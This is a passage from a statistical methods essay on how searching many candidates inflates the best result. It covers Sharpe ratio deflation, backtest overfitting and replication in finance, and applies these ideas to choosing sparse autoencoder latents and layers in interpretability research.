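Most searches include many near-copies of the same idea, so the trials are not independent. Bailey and colleagues illustrated this with 1,000 days of random prices, which contain no pattern. They searched 8,800 seasonal rules, each of which bought or sold on a fixed business day of the month, held for a fixed number of days, and exited early after a large enough loss. The best rule had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27, which would be significant at the 1% level in an ordinary test.

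If the 8,800 rules had been independent, the best should have scored about 1.9. It scored 1.27, which is what we would expect from the best of about 100 independent rules. The *effective number of trials*, the number of independent candidates that would inflate the best result by the same amount, was therefore closer to 100 than to 8,800. One simulation can't give a precise estimate because the best score varies from one simulation to the next, and any number from about 30 to 400 would fit this result fairly well.

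The average correlation between trials does not determine their effective number. A simple interpolation estimates the effective number of *M* trials with average correlation *r* as *r* + (1 − *r*)*M*, which gives about 500 for 1,000 trials with an average correlation of 0.5. But if all 1,000 strategies share a common component that accounts for half the variance of each, the best is inflated about as much as the best of 53 independent strategies. If they instead form two equal, uncorrelated groups of identical copies, the average correlation is still about 0.5, but the effective number is 2.

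Reducing *N* to account for correlation can correct for it twice, because correlation can also reduce *V*. A component shared by all the strategies moves their scores up or down together, so it does not add to the variance across trials. In the common-component example, *V* is already half what it would be for independent strategies, and the formula gives the right benchmark with *N* left at 1,000. The two groups of copies do require a smaller *N*, because copying strategies within a group does not reduce the variance between groups. A sensible approach is therefore to group strategies with similar returns, compute one Sharpe ratio for each group, and take both *N* and *V* from the groups.

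Grouping strategies requires their return series. With those, an analyst can run White's bootstrap, which accounts for the correlations without an effective number of trials. The deflated Sharpe ratio is most useful when the analyst has only summary figures, but the effective number is then partly guesswork. *A Data Science Solution to the Multiple-Testing Crisis in Financial Research* (2019) therefore recommends that researchers disclose the results they discarded, and uses a record of this kind to compute the deflated ratio of a real strategy.

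### What a score of 0.95 guarantees

Unlike the reality check's p-value, the original deflated Sharpe ratio does not correspond to a fixed error rate. Its formula subtracts a benchmark that allows for the luck of picking the best strategy, then divides by the standard error of a single strategy's Sharpe ratio. But the highest Sharpe ratio among many worthless strategies varies much less than a single one. With 1,000 independent trials, its standard deviation is only about 0.35 standard errors.

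This makes the test much stricter than its 0.95 threshold suggests. If 1,000 independent strategies are all worthless and their scores vary only through sampling noise, the best one must score about 4.9 standard errors above zero to reach a deflated ratio of 0.95, which happens in about one search in 2,000. A threshold of 3.9 standard errors would already limit false positives to one search in twenty, but a strategy with that score has a deflated ratio of only about 0.74.

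Reporting too few trials easily outweighs this extra strictness. If the analyst tries the same 1,000 strategies but reports only ten, the threshold falls to about 3.2 standard errors, and the best strategy passes nearly half the time even if it is worthless.

This strictness can mean rejecting real signals. Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, ran a simulation with five real signals among 40 candidates and compared choosing the best candidate overall with choosing only from those that passed four criteria, including a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95. When the real signals had an expected score of 1.44 standard errors, choosing the best overall picked a worthless candidate in 24% of runs. Applying the criteria eliminated those errors, but a candidate passed in only 4.7% of runs. At 2.87 standard errors, choosing the best overall was wrong in just 1% of runs, while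 no candidate passed the criteria in about 40%.

These acceptance rates are about what a threshold of 3.8 standard errors would produce, roughly the level the deflated ratio requires with 40 trials. A threshold of 3.0 would have been enough to keep the family-wise error rate at 5%. By the same arithmetic, a real signal would have passed that lower threshold in about 25% of runs at the weaker strength and 95% at the stronger one.

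López de Prado and his co-authors have since revised the formula. According to skills.sh's *Sharpe Ratio Non-IID Corrections*, an unofficial implementation, the March 2026 version of *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* divides by the standard deviation of the maximum instead of the winner's standard error. With 1,000 independent worthless trials, this lowers the threshold from 4.9 to about 3.8 standard errors. The error rate is then about 6%, slightly above the nominal 5% because the distribution of the maximum has a longer right tail than a normal distribution.

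The revision also changes the standard error in the test of a single strategy. It evaluates the standard error at the benchmark ratio rather than the observed one, so skewness and kurtosis drop out when the benchmark is zero. It also allows for correlation between successive returns, which *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (2026), a journal article by the same three researchers, addresses too. If the correlation is 0.2, the variance of an estimated ratio near zero is 1.5 times what it would be with independent returns. With that correlation, the revised formula gives 0.966 against a benchmark of zero for the fund with two years of monthly returns, compared with 0.913 under the original. A deflated or probabilistic Sharpe ratio is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst says which version produced it.

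### Winning on one half of the data and losing on the other

Another way to assess a search is to check whether the strategy it selects also does well on data not used to select it. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, do this by repeatedly splitting the history in two. Their *probability of backtest overfitting* is the probability that the strategy with the best score on one half scores below the median on the other. The procedure starts from the same kind of table as the reality check, with periods as rows.

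1. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16, keeping the order of the days within each block.
2. List every way to choose half of the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways.
3. For each choice, find the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio on the chosen half.
4. Rank that strategy among all the strategies on the other half.
5. Report the share of choices in which it ranks below the median.

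Each half is used in turn for choosing and for testing, so a difference between the two periods cannot bias the comparison in one direction. In one of Bailey and colleagues' examples, the chosen strategy fell below the median in 74% of the splits and lost money in about 78%. With a real investment strategy, the chosen version fell below the median in at most 4% of the splits and lost money in only 3%.

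If the strategies are all worthless and independent, the winner on one half is equally likely to land above or below the median on the other, so the expected share below the median is 50%. The share can exceed 50% because the two halves come from the same history. If the strategies all have the same average return over the whole period, the one that does best on the first half must do worst on the second.

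Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy when the probability of overfitting exceeds 0.05, but this probability is not a p-value and the threshold does not fix an error rate. Their standard error for it, less than 0.0045, treats the 12,870 splits as independent. But the splits all rearrange the same 16 blocks, so the estimate could be very different for another historical period.

The measure also compares the winner with the other candidates rather than with a fixed benchmark. If a hundred strategies all make money and are equally good, the probability of overfitting is about 50%, because choosing among them gains nothing. If instead a hundred strategies break even and another hundred trade so often that they lose heavily to trading costs, the winner will always come from the first group and rank above the median. The probability of overfitting is then zero, although none of the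 200 strategies makes money. Adding hopeless candidates therefore makes this measure more lenient, whereas it makes White's test stricter.

Bailey and colleagues prefer their procedure to setting aside a single test period, partly because a short test period provides little evidence and researchers usually know what markets did during it. They also object that using a single test period doesn't account for the number of strategies tried. That objection holds only if the researcher looked at the test period while searching.

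### How far real backtests shrink

The formulas predict what a search among worthless strategies would produce, but finding out how much real results shrink takes data. Some of the best evidence comes from Quantopian, a company that let the public write and backtest trading algorithms on its website. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these algorithms with their performance on at least six months of later data. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later ratio. The more backtests a user had run on an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short of its backtest.

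Noise in the later data accounts for part of the weak relationship. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has a standard error of about 1.4. If the true ratios of the 888 algorithms had a standard deviation of 0.5, even those true ratios would have explained only about 11% of the variation in the estimates. The link with the number of backtests is more direct evidence of a search effect, because noise in the later data alone would not hurt the most heavily tested algorithms more. But this link is observational, and people who ran more backtests may have been working on different kinds of strategy or may have kept testing because their idea was weak.

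The evidence from academic finance points to a smaller bias. A *return predictor* is a company characteristic, such as the ratio of book value to market value, that is supposed to show which shares will do better. Researchers usually report the average return of a portfolio that buys the favoured shares and bets against the others. They also report the *t-statistic*, which is that average divided by its standard error, and the conventional threshold for it is about 2. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *…and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, counted at least 316 predictors that researchers had already tested and argued that a new one should have a t-statistic above 3, which lowers the p-value threshold from about 0.05 to about 0.003.

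Zheng cites two large follow-up studies that seem to support them. McLean and Pontiff found that the returns of 97 published predictors were 26% lower after the original sample period and 58% lower after publication. Hou and colleagues re-ran 452 published anomalies and found that 65% missed the conventional t-statistic threshold of 1.96, and 82% missed a threshold of 2.78, which adjusts for multiple testing.

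Neither study isolates the search effect. The extra fall after publication may come from investors trading on the published result, which would remove a real pattern, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the bias from searching. Hou and colleagues gave very small companies less weight than many of the original studies had, and some of their failures to replicate come from that change in the test.

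Chen and Zimmermann (2020), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, examined 156 published predictors and estimated that correcting for publication bias lowers their average return by only about 12%. The predictors' t-statistics are widely spread, and many are far higher than luck would produce. If most of the predictors were luck, their t-statistics would cluster just above the level that journals require. In a simple model where true effects and noise are both normal and centred on zero, the share of an estimate due to noise is one divided by the variance of the t-statistics. A share of 12% therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.9, whereas pure noise would give 1.

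Marginal results can need a strict threshold even when the average bias is small. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, find that correcting for multiple testing cuts marginal Sharpe ratios heavily but the highest ones only moderately. So a set of predictors with many strong members can have a low average bias even if several of its weakest members are false.

The harder disagreement is about how many predictors researchers tried and never published. Harvey, Liu and Zhu need an estimate of those failures to set a threshold, but published results contain little information about them. Chen and Zimmermann avoid much of this problem by estimating the bias only among predictors plausible enough for economists to propose and journal referees to accept. Their 12% estimate would therefore be a poor guide to the bias in a computer search through thousands of accounting ratios, where nearly all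 the candidates may be worthless.

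## Sparse autoencoder features that track a label

A search through an autoencoder's latents is more like the computer search through accounting ratios than the list of published return predictors, because no economist or referee judged the latents plausible beforehand. But unlike most analysts in finance, interpretability researchers can rerun the model on the same sentences and record the activation of every latent, so no candidate's results are missing and nobody has to guess an effective number of trials.

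Enkhbayar used such a record to look for latents in Pythia-70M that track the sentiment of film reviews. The method, *Model-X knockoffs*, controls the false discovery rate by comparing each latent with a synthetic counterpart.

### A synthetic twin for every latent

Enkhbayar ran 4,096 labeled sentences through the model and recorded the autoencoder's latents at layer 3. The method needs an estimate of how the latents vary together, and that estimate is unreliable when there are more latents than sentences, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 with the highest average activation. This filter ignores the labels, so it can't inflate the results. But it leaves out 98% of the autoencoder's 32,768 latents, including most of those that fire rarely.

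The simplest competitor for a latent would be a copy of its activations shuffled across the sentences. Shuffling would remove any information about sentiment, but it would also remove the correlations with other latents. A fair competitor has to keep those correlations, because a latent can look useful merely by tending to fire alongside an informative one. The knockoff procedure has four steps.

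1. Generate a twin for each latent without looking at the labels. Swapping any latent with its twin must leave the joint distribution of all the latents and twins unchanged.
2. Fit one model that predicts the label from all 512 latents and all 512 twins. Enkhbayar used a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.
3. For each latent, compute *W*, the absolute size of its coefficient minus the absolute size of its twin's.
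4. Find the smallest threshold *t* at which (1 + the number of latents with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (the number with *W* ≥ *t*) is no greater than the target rate *q*. Select every latent with *W* ≥ *t*.

A latent is null if it adds no information about the label beyond what the other latents provide. A null latent is interchangeable with its twin, so its *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of null latents with *W* above *t* should therefore roughly equal the number below −*t*, which the researcher can count. The extra 1 in the numerator makes the guarantee hold in finite samples.

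With *q* = 0.1, Enkhbayar obtained a threshold of 0.158 and selected 129 latents. The numerator, which is one plus the number of latents with a *W* of −0.158 or less, can be at most 12.9, so there can be at most 11 such latents. Unless some values were tied, there must have been exactly 11, because with only ten the threshold could have dropped past the next latent, whatever the sign of its *W*, and still have met the target. The estimated share of false discoveries is 12/129, or 9.3%.

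The evidence is much stronger for some of the 129 selected latents than for others. The ten highest values of *W* lie between 0.82 and 1.55, while the most negative value among all 512 latents is −0.445, so luck is unlikely to explain the top ten. The lowest selected latent scored 0.158, only just above the highest rejected one at 0.157.

### Testing the claims about the 129

The theorem allows the latents to have any distribution, but the twins have to come from that distribution too. Enkhbayar writes that the guarantee holds whatever the distribution, yet drew the twins from a Gaussian with matching means and covariances. Latent 26371, which has the third-highest *W*, is exactly zero on all but 5.2% of the sentences. Its Gaussian twin is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. The two are easy to tell apart, so the swapping condition in the first step fails.

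The mismatch may do little harm for latents that fire on most sentences, because a regression depends mainly on means and covariances. It matters more when latents depend on each other in ways that correlations miss. Suppose latent B fires only when an informative latent A is very active, and very high values of A are especially strong evidence of a positive review. B then improves a linear model even though it has no information about the label beyond what A provides. A proper twin of B would improve the model just as much, but a Gaussian twin copies only the correlation with A, so B will tend to score higher than its twin and become a false discovery. The actual false discovery rate could therefore be above 0.1. A researcher could measure it by keeping the real activations, generating artificial labels from a few chosen latents, and counting how many other latents the procedure selects.

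The twins are also random, and Enkhbayar reports only one draw, from a single seed. Another draw would change every *W*, and latents near the threshold would enter or leave the list. Even with perfect twins, the procedure limits the share of false positives only on average over repetitions, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's suggested wording that at most 10% of the 129 latents are false positives.

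Enkhbayar's other supporting figures are weaker than they look. The average *W* of the selected latents is 5.4 times the average absolute *W* of the rejected ones, and Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, is 1.79. But the latents were sorted into these groups by *W*, so comparing the groups on *W* is circular analysis of the kind that Vul and colleagues found in brain imaging. Selecting the top quarter of values from pure normal noise would give a ratio of about 2.0 and, by the same formula, a Cohen's *d* of about 2.7.

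Enkhbayar also reports an accuracy of 77.4%, measured on the sentences used to fit the classifier. In the paper's text, this is the accuracy of the classifier with all the latents and twins, but in a caption it is the accuracy of one that uses only the selected latents. The difference matters because an unpenalised linear classifier would correctly fit about 72% of 4,096 coin-toss labels with 1,024 columns of noise, but about 57% with 129 columns. The penalty lowers the 72% figure, but measuring how well either classifier predicts sentiment would still require held-out sentences.

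The procedure can reject latents that track sentiment, so their rejection doesn't show that 75% of the highly active latents "represent noise or spurious correlations", as the paper claims. If two latents both track sentiment and fire on the same sentences, neither adds information once the other is known, so the procedure may reject both. The test can also miss a latent that does add information. Enkhbayar's construction makes all 512 twins differ from their originals by the same amount, which has to be small if even a few of the latents nearly duplicate one another. The twins are then close copies, and an informative latent will hardly score higher than its own twin.

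The signs of *W* give a rough upper limit on the number of null latents. Of the 512 values, 332 were positive and 180 were not. Null latents should fall on each side equally often, so there can't be many more than 360 of them (70%). There may be far fewer, because informative latents also sometimes score below their twins. Enkhbayar interprets the latents with the most negative values as "actively misleading", but null latents are expected to produce values like these, and the method uses them to set the threshold.

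If the Gaussian twins are good enough, the result supports the claim that most of the 129 latents each help predict sentiment, even when the other 511 are known. Latents from an autoencoder whose directions were frozen at random could also do this, and the model may not use any of this information.

### Betting on ablations

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) tests latents by removing them. The test uses *e-values* instead of p-values. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the null at odds that would be fair if the null were true, so a large e-value is evidence against the null.

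A simple version of the bet compares the model's score for the correct answer on each prompt before and after ablating the latent. The drop in score is scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and the null hypothesis is that the average drop is zero or less. After each prompt, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + 0.5 × the drop, a factor that is at most 1 on average under the null. If ablation lowers the score by 0.2 on every prompt, wealth starting at 1 dollar grows by 10% each time and passes 20 dollars after 32 prompts. Under the null, expected wealth is at most 1 dollar, so the chance of holding at least 20 is at most one in twenty. An e-value of 20 is therefore significant at 0.05 for a single latent.

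For a search over *K* latents, Khera used the *e-BH procedure*, a version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest *k* at which the *k*-th e-value is at least *K*/(*kα*), and accepts the first *k* latents. The expected share of false discoveries is then at most *α*. If the procedure accepts *R* latents, each has an e-value of at least *K*/(*αR*), so its share of the list, 1/*R*, is at most *α*/*K* times its e-value. The share of false discoveries is the sum of these shares over the accepted null latents, so it is at most *α*/*K* times the sum of the e-values of all null latents. There are at most *K* null latents, each with an expected e-value of at most 1, so the expected share of false discoveries is at most *α*.

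This proof works however the latents are correlated, because expected values add even when the variables are dependent. For 89 latents, the version of Benjamini-Hochberg for p-values that holds under any dependence would be about five times stricter than the standard one.

The proof also shows why a researcher may stop at any sample size. No rule for quitting a fair or unfavourable game can raise a gambler's expected wealth above the initial stake. The e-values at the moment of stopping therefore still have expected values of at most 1 under the null, and the rest of the proof holds. By contrast, someone who recalculates an ordinary p-value after every prompt and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will almost always reject a true null eventually. A researcher who uses e-values must still set each bet before seeing the next result, and must choose the 89 candidates without using the ablation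 results that test them.

E-values are less sensitive than p-values. A result three standard errors above zero has a one-sided p-value of 0.0013. Even the best bet on normal data, chosen with hindsight, would give that result an e-value of only 90, which is about as convincing as a p-value of 0.011. Khera tested the procedure on a synthetic task with known answers, and it made no false discoveries in ten runs with *α* = 0.05. It found features with larger causal effects more readily.

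Khera tested 89 latents in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, where the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The procedure accepted six latents, so each must have had an e-value of at least 89/(6 × 0.05), or about 297. Five of the six already had published interpretations that match the structure of the task.

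Khera reports that knockoffs with a Gaussian fit found nothing on the same data. This is weaker evidence against knockoffs than it seems. The rule Enkhbayar used can't return a short list. Because of the 1 in the numerator, it needs at least 1/*q* latents above *t* even when there are none below −*t*, which is 20 latents at a target of 0.05. If Khera applied the same rule at that level, the procedure could not have reported six latents, however strong they were.

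### Predicting the label and affecting the output

Knockoffs and paired ablations also test different null hypotheses. For knockoffs, a latent is null if it adds no information about the label beyond what the other latents provide. For Khera's paired ablations, it is null if removing it does not hurt the model's performance on average. A latent can be null in either sense without being null in the other. One that tracks the label may have no effect when ablated, and one that is active at a constant level on every prompt predicts nothing, although removing it may badly disrupt the model.

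*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi, 2026) studies the same model and task. GPT-2 small answered 79.7% of 300 prompts correctly. Of the 24,576 latents at layer 8, 146 fired significantly differently on failures and successes after Holm's correction. The latent most strongly associated with failure, number 17,491, had a Cohen's *d* of 2.93. It fires almost exclusively when the object changing hands is "the keys", and GPT-2 failed on 93.3% of those 45 prompts. But setting the latent to zero on those prompts lowered the number of correct answers from three to two. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examines this gap between scoring latents by their activations and intervening on them.

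Holm's correction worked as intended here, because the correlation is real. But going by the percentages, 42 of the 61 failures came from the prompts about keys, so any latent that responds to the word "keys" would be associated with failure. The 300 prompts are therefore far from 300 independent observations about why the model fails. A resampling test would have to draw all the prompts about one object together, as it would with sentences from the same document, and would probably find much weaker evidence for many of the 146.

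An ablation test also needs a well-chosen null. Removing almost any active latent disturbs the model, so an effect above zero may be weak evidence about that latent in particular. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) therefore compares latents tied to a single token with size-matched random controls. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating the single-token latents differed significantly in effect from ablating the controls at all 26 layers for one family of autoencoders, and at 24 of 25 layers for another, after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Each layer's test compares whole groups of latents, so the results show that single-token latents differ from random ones as a class but don't identify which latents are responsible.

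### Latents as thousands of outcomes

The null hypothesis is easier to defend in a randomised experiment, because if the treatment did nothing, any difference between the treatment and control groups is due to chance. Two research teams have used autoencoder latents to find out what a treatment changed in texts or images. They use the network only as a measuring instrument and treat each latent as a possible outcome.

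Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, reanalysed an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues. Participants saw a tweet from someone who had joined a campaign against defunding the police, and wrote down why they thought this person had joined. The two versions of the tweet differed in whether the person had joined before or after reading an article that supported the campaign. Carlson passed the 1,033 answers through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which latents at layer 12 fired on each answer; 12,005 latents fired at least once. For each of these, the null hypothesis is that the version of the tweet did not change the probability that the latent fires.

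Carlson controls the *k-family-wise error rate*, the probability of *k* or more false discoveries. With *k* = 1 this is the ordinary family-wise error rate. A larger *k* allows a few false discoveries so that the list can be longer. The threshold comes from a *Gaussian multiplier bootstrap*, which perturbs the data with random weights instead of resampling rows.

1. Arrange the estimated effects in a table with one row per answer and one column per latent, and subtract each column's average.
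2. Draw one random number from the standard normal distribution for each answer, and multiply the answer's whole row by it.
3. Add up each column and divide by its standard error.
4. Keep the *k*-th largest absolute value.
5. Repeat 10,000 times. The threshold is the value that 95% of the results fall below.

With *k* = 1, this is almost White's reality check, plus Hansen's division by the standard error and the strong control that Romano and Wolf required for a list of discoveries. The answers come from different people, so Carlson doesn't need to resample them in runs, the way White resampled trading days.

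Carlson also addresses a gap in White's theory, which assumes a fixed number of candidates. The new theorems let the number of latents *p* grow much faster than the number of texts *n*, provided that (ln *pn*)^5/*n* shrinks towards zero. They still describe very large samples. With 12,005 latents and 1,033 answers, the ratio is about 1,100, and for general *k* the underlying theory multiplies it by *k*^8. The threshold may still be accurate, since such conditions are usually far stricter than necessary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it at this sample size, especially for latents that rarely fire. Because the tweets were assigned at random, a researcher could avoid the approximation by reshuffling the assignments many times and recording the largest statistic each time.

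With *k* = 1, only two latents passed. Both respond to mentions of articles, and the version of the tweet changed how often they fired by about 13 percentage points. The bootstrap allows for correlation between the latents, but Bonferroni's correction would have given the same list here. It requires a test statistic of about 4.6, and the two latents had 4.8 and 5.0, while the next highest had 4.3.

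With *k* = 5, the list grew to 11 latents, with statistics of 3.89 or more. The guarantee allows up to four of them to be false. The expected number is lower, because even if none of the 12,005 latents had a real effect, only about one would exceed 3.89 on average. Seven of the 11 descriptions, which another language model wrote, mention an article, so several of the latents may reflect the same change rather than separate findings. The error rate doesn't cover these descriptions, which Carlson evaluates separately on held-out texts. It also doesn't cover the choice of model, layer and autoencoder, which Carlson suggests researchers could register in advance.

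In Carlson's second application, the correction achieves little because the null hypothesis is badly chosen. The application tests 3,915 latents that fired on at least one of 503 answers to a survey question about the causes of inflation. The null hypothesis is that a latent's probability of firing is zero, which a single firing is enough to refute, so there were no false discoveries to control. Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, the 818 latents that Carlson reports as discoveries are roughly those that fired on at least 2.5% of the answers. The intervals are more useful. For example, the interval for the share of people whose answers contain political commentary is 84% to 94%, adjusted for the thousands of other latents.

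### When everything is significant

The overlapping latents in Carlson's list illustrate a problem that gets worse as the sample grows. Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, observe that latents rarely respond to just one concept. If a treatment makes people wear glasses, the latent for glasses will change, but so will any latent that responds even slightly to glasses. These small changes are real effects, so a large enough trial will detect them all. Bonferroni's threshold depends on the number of latents and stays fixed as the trial grows, while the test statistic of every affected latent increases with the square root of the sample size. With 9,216 latents, the threshold is about 4.55 standard errors. A latent that the treatment shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation has an even chance of passing it in a trial of about 8,300 people.

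The treatment does affect each of these latents, so the null hypothesis of no effect is false for all of them. The problem is therefore not a search effect, and a stricter threshold won't fix it. But a scientist wants to know what the treatment changed, and a list of hundreds of latents that all partly reflect glasses answers that question poorly.

*Neural Effect Search*, the procedure that Mencattini and colleagues propose, finds one effect at a time. It compares the treated and control groups on every latent with a two-sample t-test, applies Bonferroni's correction, and selects the latent with the largest effect among those that pass. It then splits the subjects at the median of that latent, uses regression to remove what the latent predicts in the remaining latents, and repeats the comparison within each half. A latent that changed only because it partly reflects glasses should now show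 little difference between the groups. The procedure continues adding latents until none passes.

The first round validly tests whether the treatment changed anything, which is the kind of hypothesis the reality check tests. It uses Bonferroni's correction rather than a bootstrap, so it is stricter than the reality check would be. The later rounds have a weaker basis, because comparing people with similar values of an affected latent can create false effects. Suppose a treatment and cold weather both make people wear hats. Among people with hats, those in the control group are more likely to be wearing them because of the cold, so they will also wear more scarves, even though the treatment has no effect on scarves. Mencattini and colleagues assume that this bias is small and disappears once the procedure has found every real effect.

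They also state that, as the trial grows, the probability of finding exactly the right latents approaches 1. That can't be true with a fixed significance level of 0.05, because the last round will still add a latent by luck up to 5% of the time. The level would have to shrink as the trial grows. Romano and Wolf can repeat their test without raising the error rate, but the argument for that doesn't apply here because each round runs a new test. With two real effects and three rounds, the chance of at least one false selection could be as high as 15%.

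Mencattini and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated trials with photographs of celebrities, which an autoencoder with 9,216 latents described. The simulated treatment changed how often people wore glasses and hats. With up to 1,000 pictures and strong effects, every method found the two right latents, but uncorrected tests, Benjamini-Hochberg and Bonferroni also returned many others, while Neural Effect Search returned few. When required to name exactly two latents, the alternatives to Neural Effect Search typically got only one right, because their second choice was another latent that reflected the stronger effect. When the treatment had no effect, the uncorrected tests produced false positives, while both corrections and Neural Effect Search returned essentially nothing.

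These scores depend on which latents count as correct. Mencattini and colleagues chose the single latent that best predicted each attribute, so they counted a second latent that reliably responds to glasses as an error. The comparison therefore measures how well a method avoids selecting redundant latents, and only the trials with no effect measure its false positives.

They also applied the procedure to a real experiment, in which biologists exposed ants to a treatment or a control substance and filmed them three at a time. There were only 44 videos for 4,608 latents, so they dropped Bonferroni's correction. The procedure returned two latents. One responds to grooming, which earlier studies had found that the treatment affects. The other responds to a coloured mark on the background that happened to be more common in one group.

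The treatment did not cause the mark, so one of the two discoveries is a false positive as a claim about the treatment. Mencattini and colleagues still count finding it as a strength, because the difference is present in the data and an expert can easily dismiss it. At an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, about 230 of the 4,608 latents should pass by chance in the first round alone, and the procedure continues as long as any latent passes. It is therefore hard to explain why it stopped after two discoveries, unless most of the latents were inactive or the divided groups were too small to test. The case for the grooming latent rests on the biologists' own annotations, which had established the effect before anyone searched the latents.

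## The best layer and the best attention heads

A language model has a few dozen layers and up to a few thousand attention heads, so searching them covers far fewer candidates than searching an autoencoder's features. But these searches often use little independent data, and a small sample can inflate the best score even among 32 candidates. For a search over layers, the usual correction is the *max-statistic permutation test*, which repeatedly shuffles labels or signs, records the best score after each shuffle, and compares the best observed score with the recorded ones.

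### One sign flip for all the layers

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, looked for the layer at which Mistral-7B uses what a prompt tells it about a survey respondent. The prompt describes someone by two attributes, such as age and political party, and then asks a question from a Pew Research survey. Robbani ran the model on a prompt about one group and, at the token that states the respondent's identity, replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in one layer with those recorded for another group, a method called *activation patching*. The score is how much closer this moved the model's predicted answers to the second group's real answers.

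Robbani patched each of the 32 layers in turn, and a randomly chosen layer as a control. The sweep covered 12 pairs of groups, with 20 questions per pair.

1. Take each layer's score minus the control's, and average it over the 20 questions. This gives a table with 12 rows, one for each pair of groups, and 32 columns, one for each layer.
2. Divide each column's average by its standard error to get the layer's *t*-statistic, and note the largest of the 32.
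3. Toss a coin for each pair of groups, and on tails reverse the sign of its entire row.
4. Recompute all 32 *t*-statistics and keep only the largest.
5. Do this for all 2^12 = 4,096 combinations of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose largest *t* is at least as high as the observed one.

The null hypothesis is that patching any given layer has no larger effect than patching a random one. Each difference is then as likely to be negative as positive, so reversing its sign gives an equally likely result.

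This is the permutation counterpart of White's bootstrap for trading rules. Flipping the signs of whole rows preserves the correlation between layers, just as resampling whole days preserved the correlation between rules. The random signs make the expected average zero, so they replace White's subtraction step. Dividing by the standard error is Hansen's refinement. This test is exact with as few as 12 rows, whereas White's p-value is approximate in a finite sample. But the permutation test requires the stronger assumption that the differences are symmetric around zero under the null.

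Romano and Wolf's argument for strong control applies here too, so a researcher can use the test to accept every layer above the threshold, not just the best one.

### One result with two p-values

Robbani ran six sweeps, one for each way of defining the groups. The strongest result was for groups defined by race and political ideology, where layer 11 had a *t* of 3.22. Layer 11 reached a value that high in 8 of the 4,096 sign combinations, so its p-value is 0.0020 if the researcher chose the layer in advance. At least one of the 32 layers reached 3.22 in about 270 combinations, so the p-value is 0.066 if the researcher picked layer 11 because it had the highest *t* in the sweep. None of the other five sweeps came closer to significance.

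Robbani relies on the p-value of 0.0020. The argument for this is that layer 11 had stood out in an earlier analysis without patching, and Robbani had not yet patched it for groups of this kind. The result also passes Bonferroni's correction for the 12 tests Robbani made at layers chosen beforehand, which requires a p-value below 0.0042. Someone who had run only the sweep would have to report 0.066. In either case, the effect is small. Patching layer 11 moved the predictions by about 0.007, compared with a total model error of around 0.37 on the same scale.

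Bonferroni's correction for 32 layers would have given a p-value of 32 × 0.0020, or about 0.063, slightly lower than the max-statistic test gave. This can happen because the max-statistic test applies one threshold to every layer's *t*, and with only 12 rows the layers can differ in how often a random flip produces a high value. Layer 11 reached 3.22 less often than the average layer. Converting each layer's *t* to its own p-value before taking the smallest would remove the discrepancy.

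Whether signs are flipped by item or by pair matters more than which correction is used. The 20 questions for a pair share the same two groups, so they are not 20 independent observations. When Robbani flipped the signs of all 240 items separately, the best layer was significant in four of the six sweeps, with p-values as low as 0.0005. When Robbani flipped the signs of each pair's questions together, it was significant in none. For groups defined by race and religion, the p-value rose from 0.0005 to 0.122.

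The sweeps also show why the test compares *t*-statistics rather than raw effects. Robbani counts three in which the layer with the largest average shift failed the correction while "a smaller, steadier layer passes". For race and religion, layers 7 and 10 had shifts of 0.0030 and 0.0026 and failed, while layer 1 passed with 0.0010. For religion and party, the largest shifts were at layers 11 and 12, but layer 8 passed. The third sweep, for education and income, does not fit the description because every layer failed, including the one with the largest shift in the whole study. Layers 1 and 8 passed with item-by-item flips, but neither sweep had a significant layer when the flips were done by pair. The largest average was therefore a poor guide to the best layer in all three sweeps, but the data do not firmly establish a different best layer in any of them.

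### How much the best layer is inflated

Two papers from November 2026 measured the search effect for layers directly. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained probes at every depth of three small models, including all 29 depths of Qwen3-1.7B. The probes predict whether a model's answer will be right from its state just before it answers. Kazei reports the margin between the accuracy at the best depth and that of a classifier that sees only information about the question. To measure how much of this margin comes from choosing the best depth, Kazei repeated the whole procedure with shuffled labels. The margin then averaged 0.6 percentage points, with a 95th percentile of 1.3.

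One of Kazei's own results is too small to pass the comparison with shuffled runs. For Llama 3.2 3B, the margin over the strongest question-only classifier was 0.94 points. It was positive in all 30 random subsamples of the data, ranging from 0.21 to 1.88, but each subsample picked its own best depth, so they all contain the same upward bias and averaging them does not remove it. The comparison is approximate because the shuffled runs used a simpler classifier based only on the words of the question. The real margins over that simpler classifier were far above the shuffled ones.

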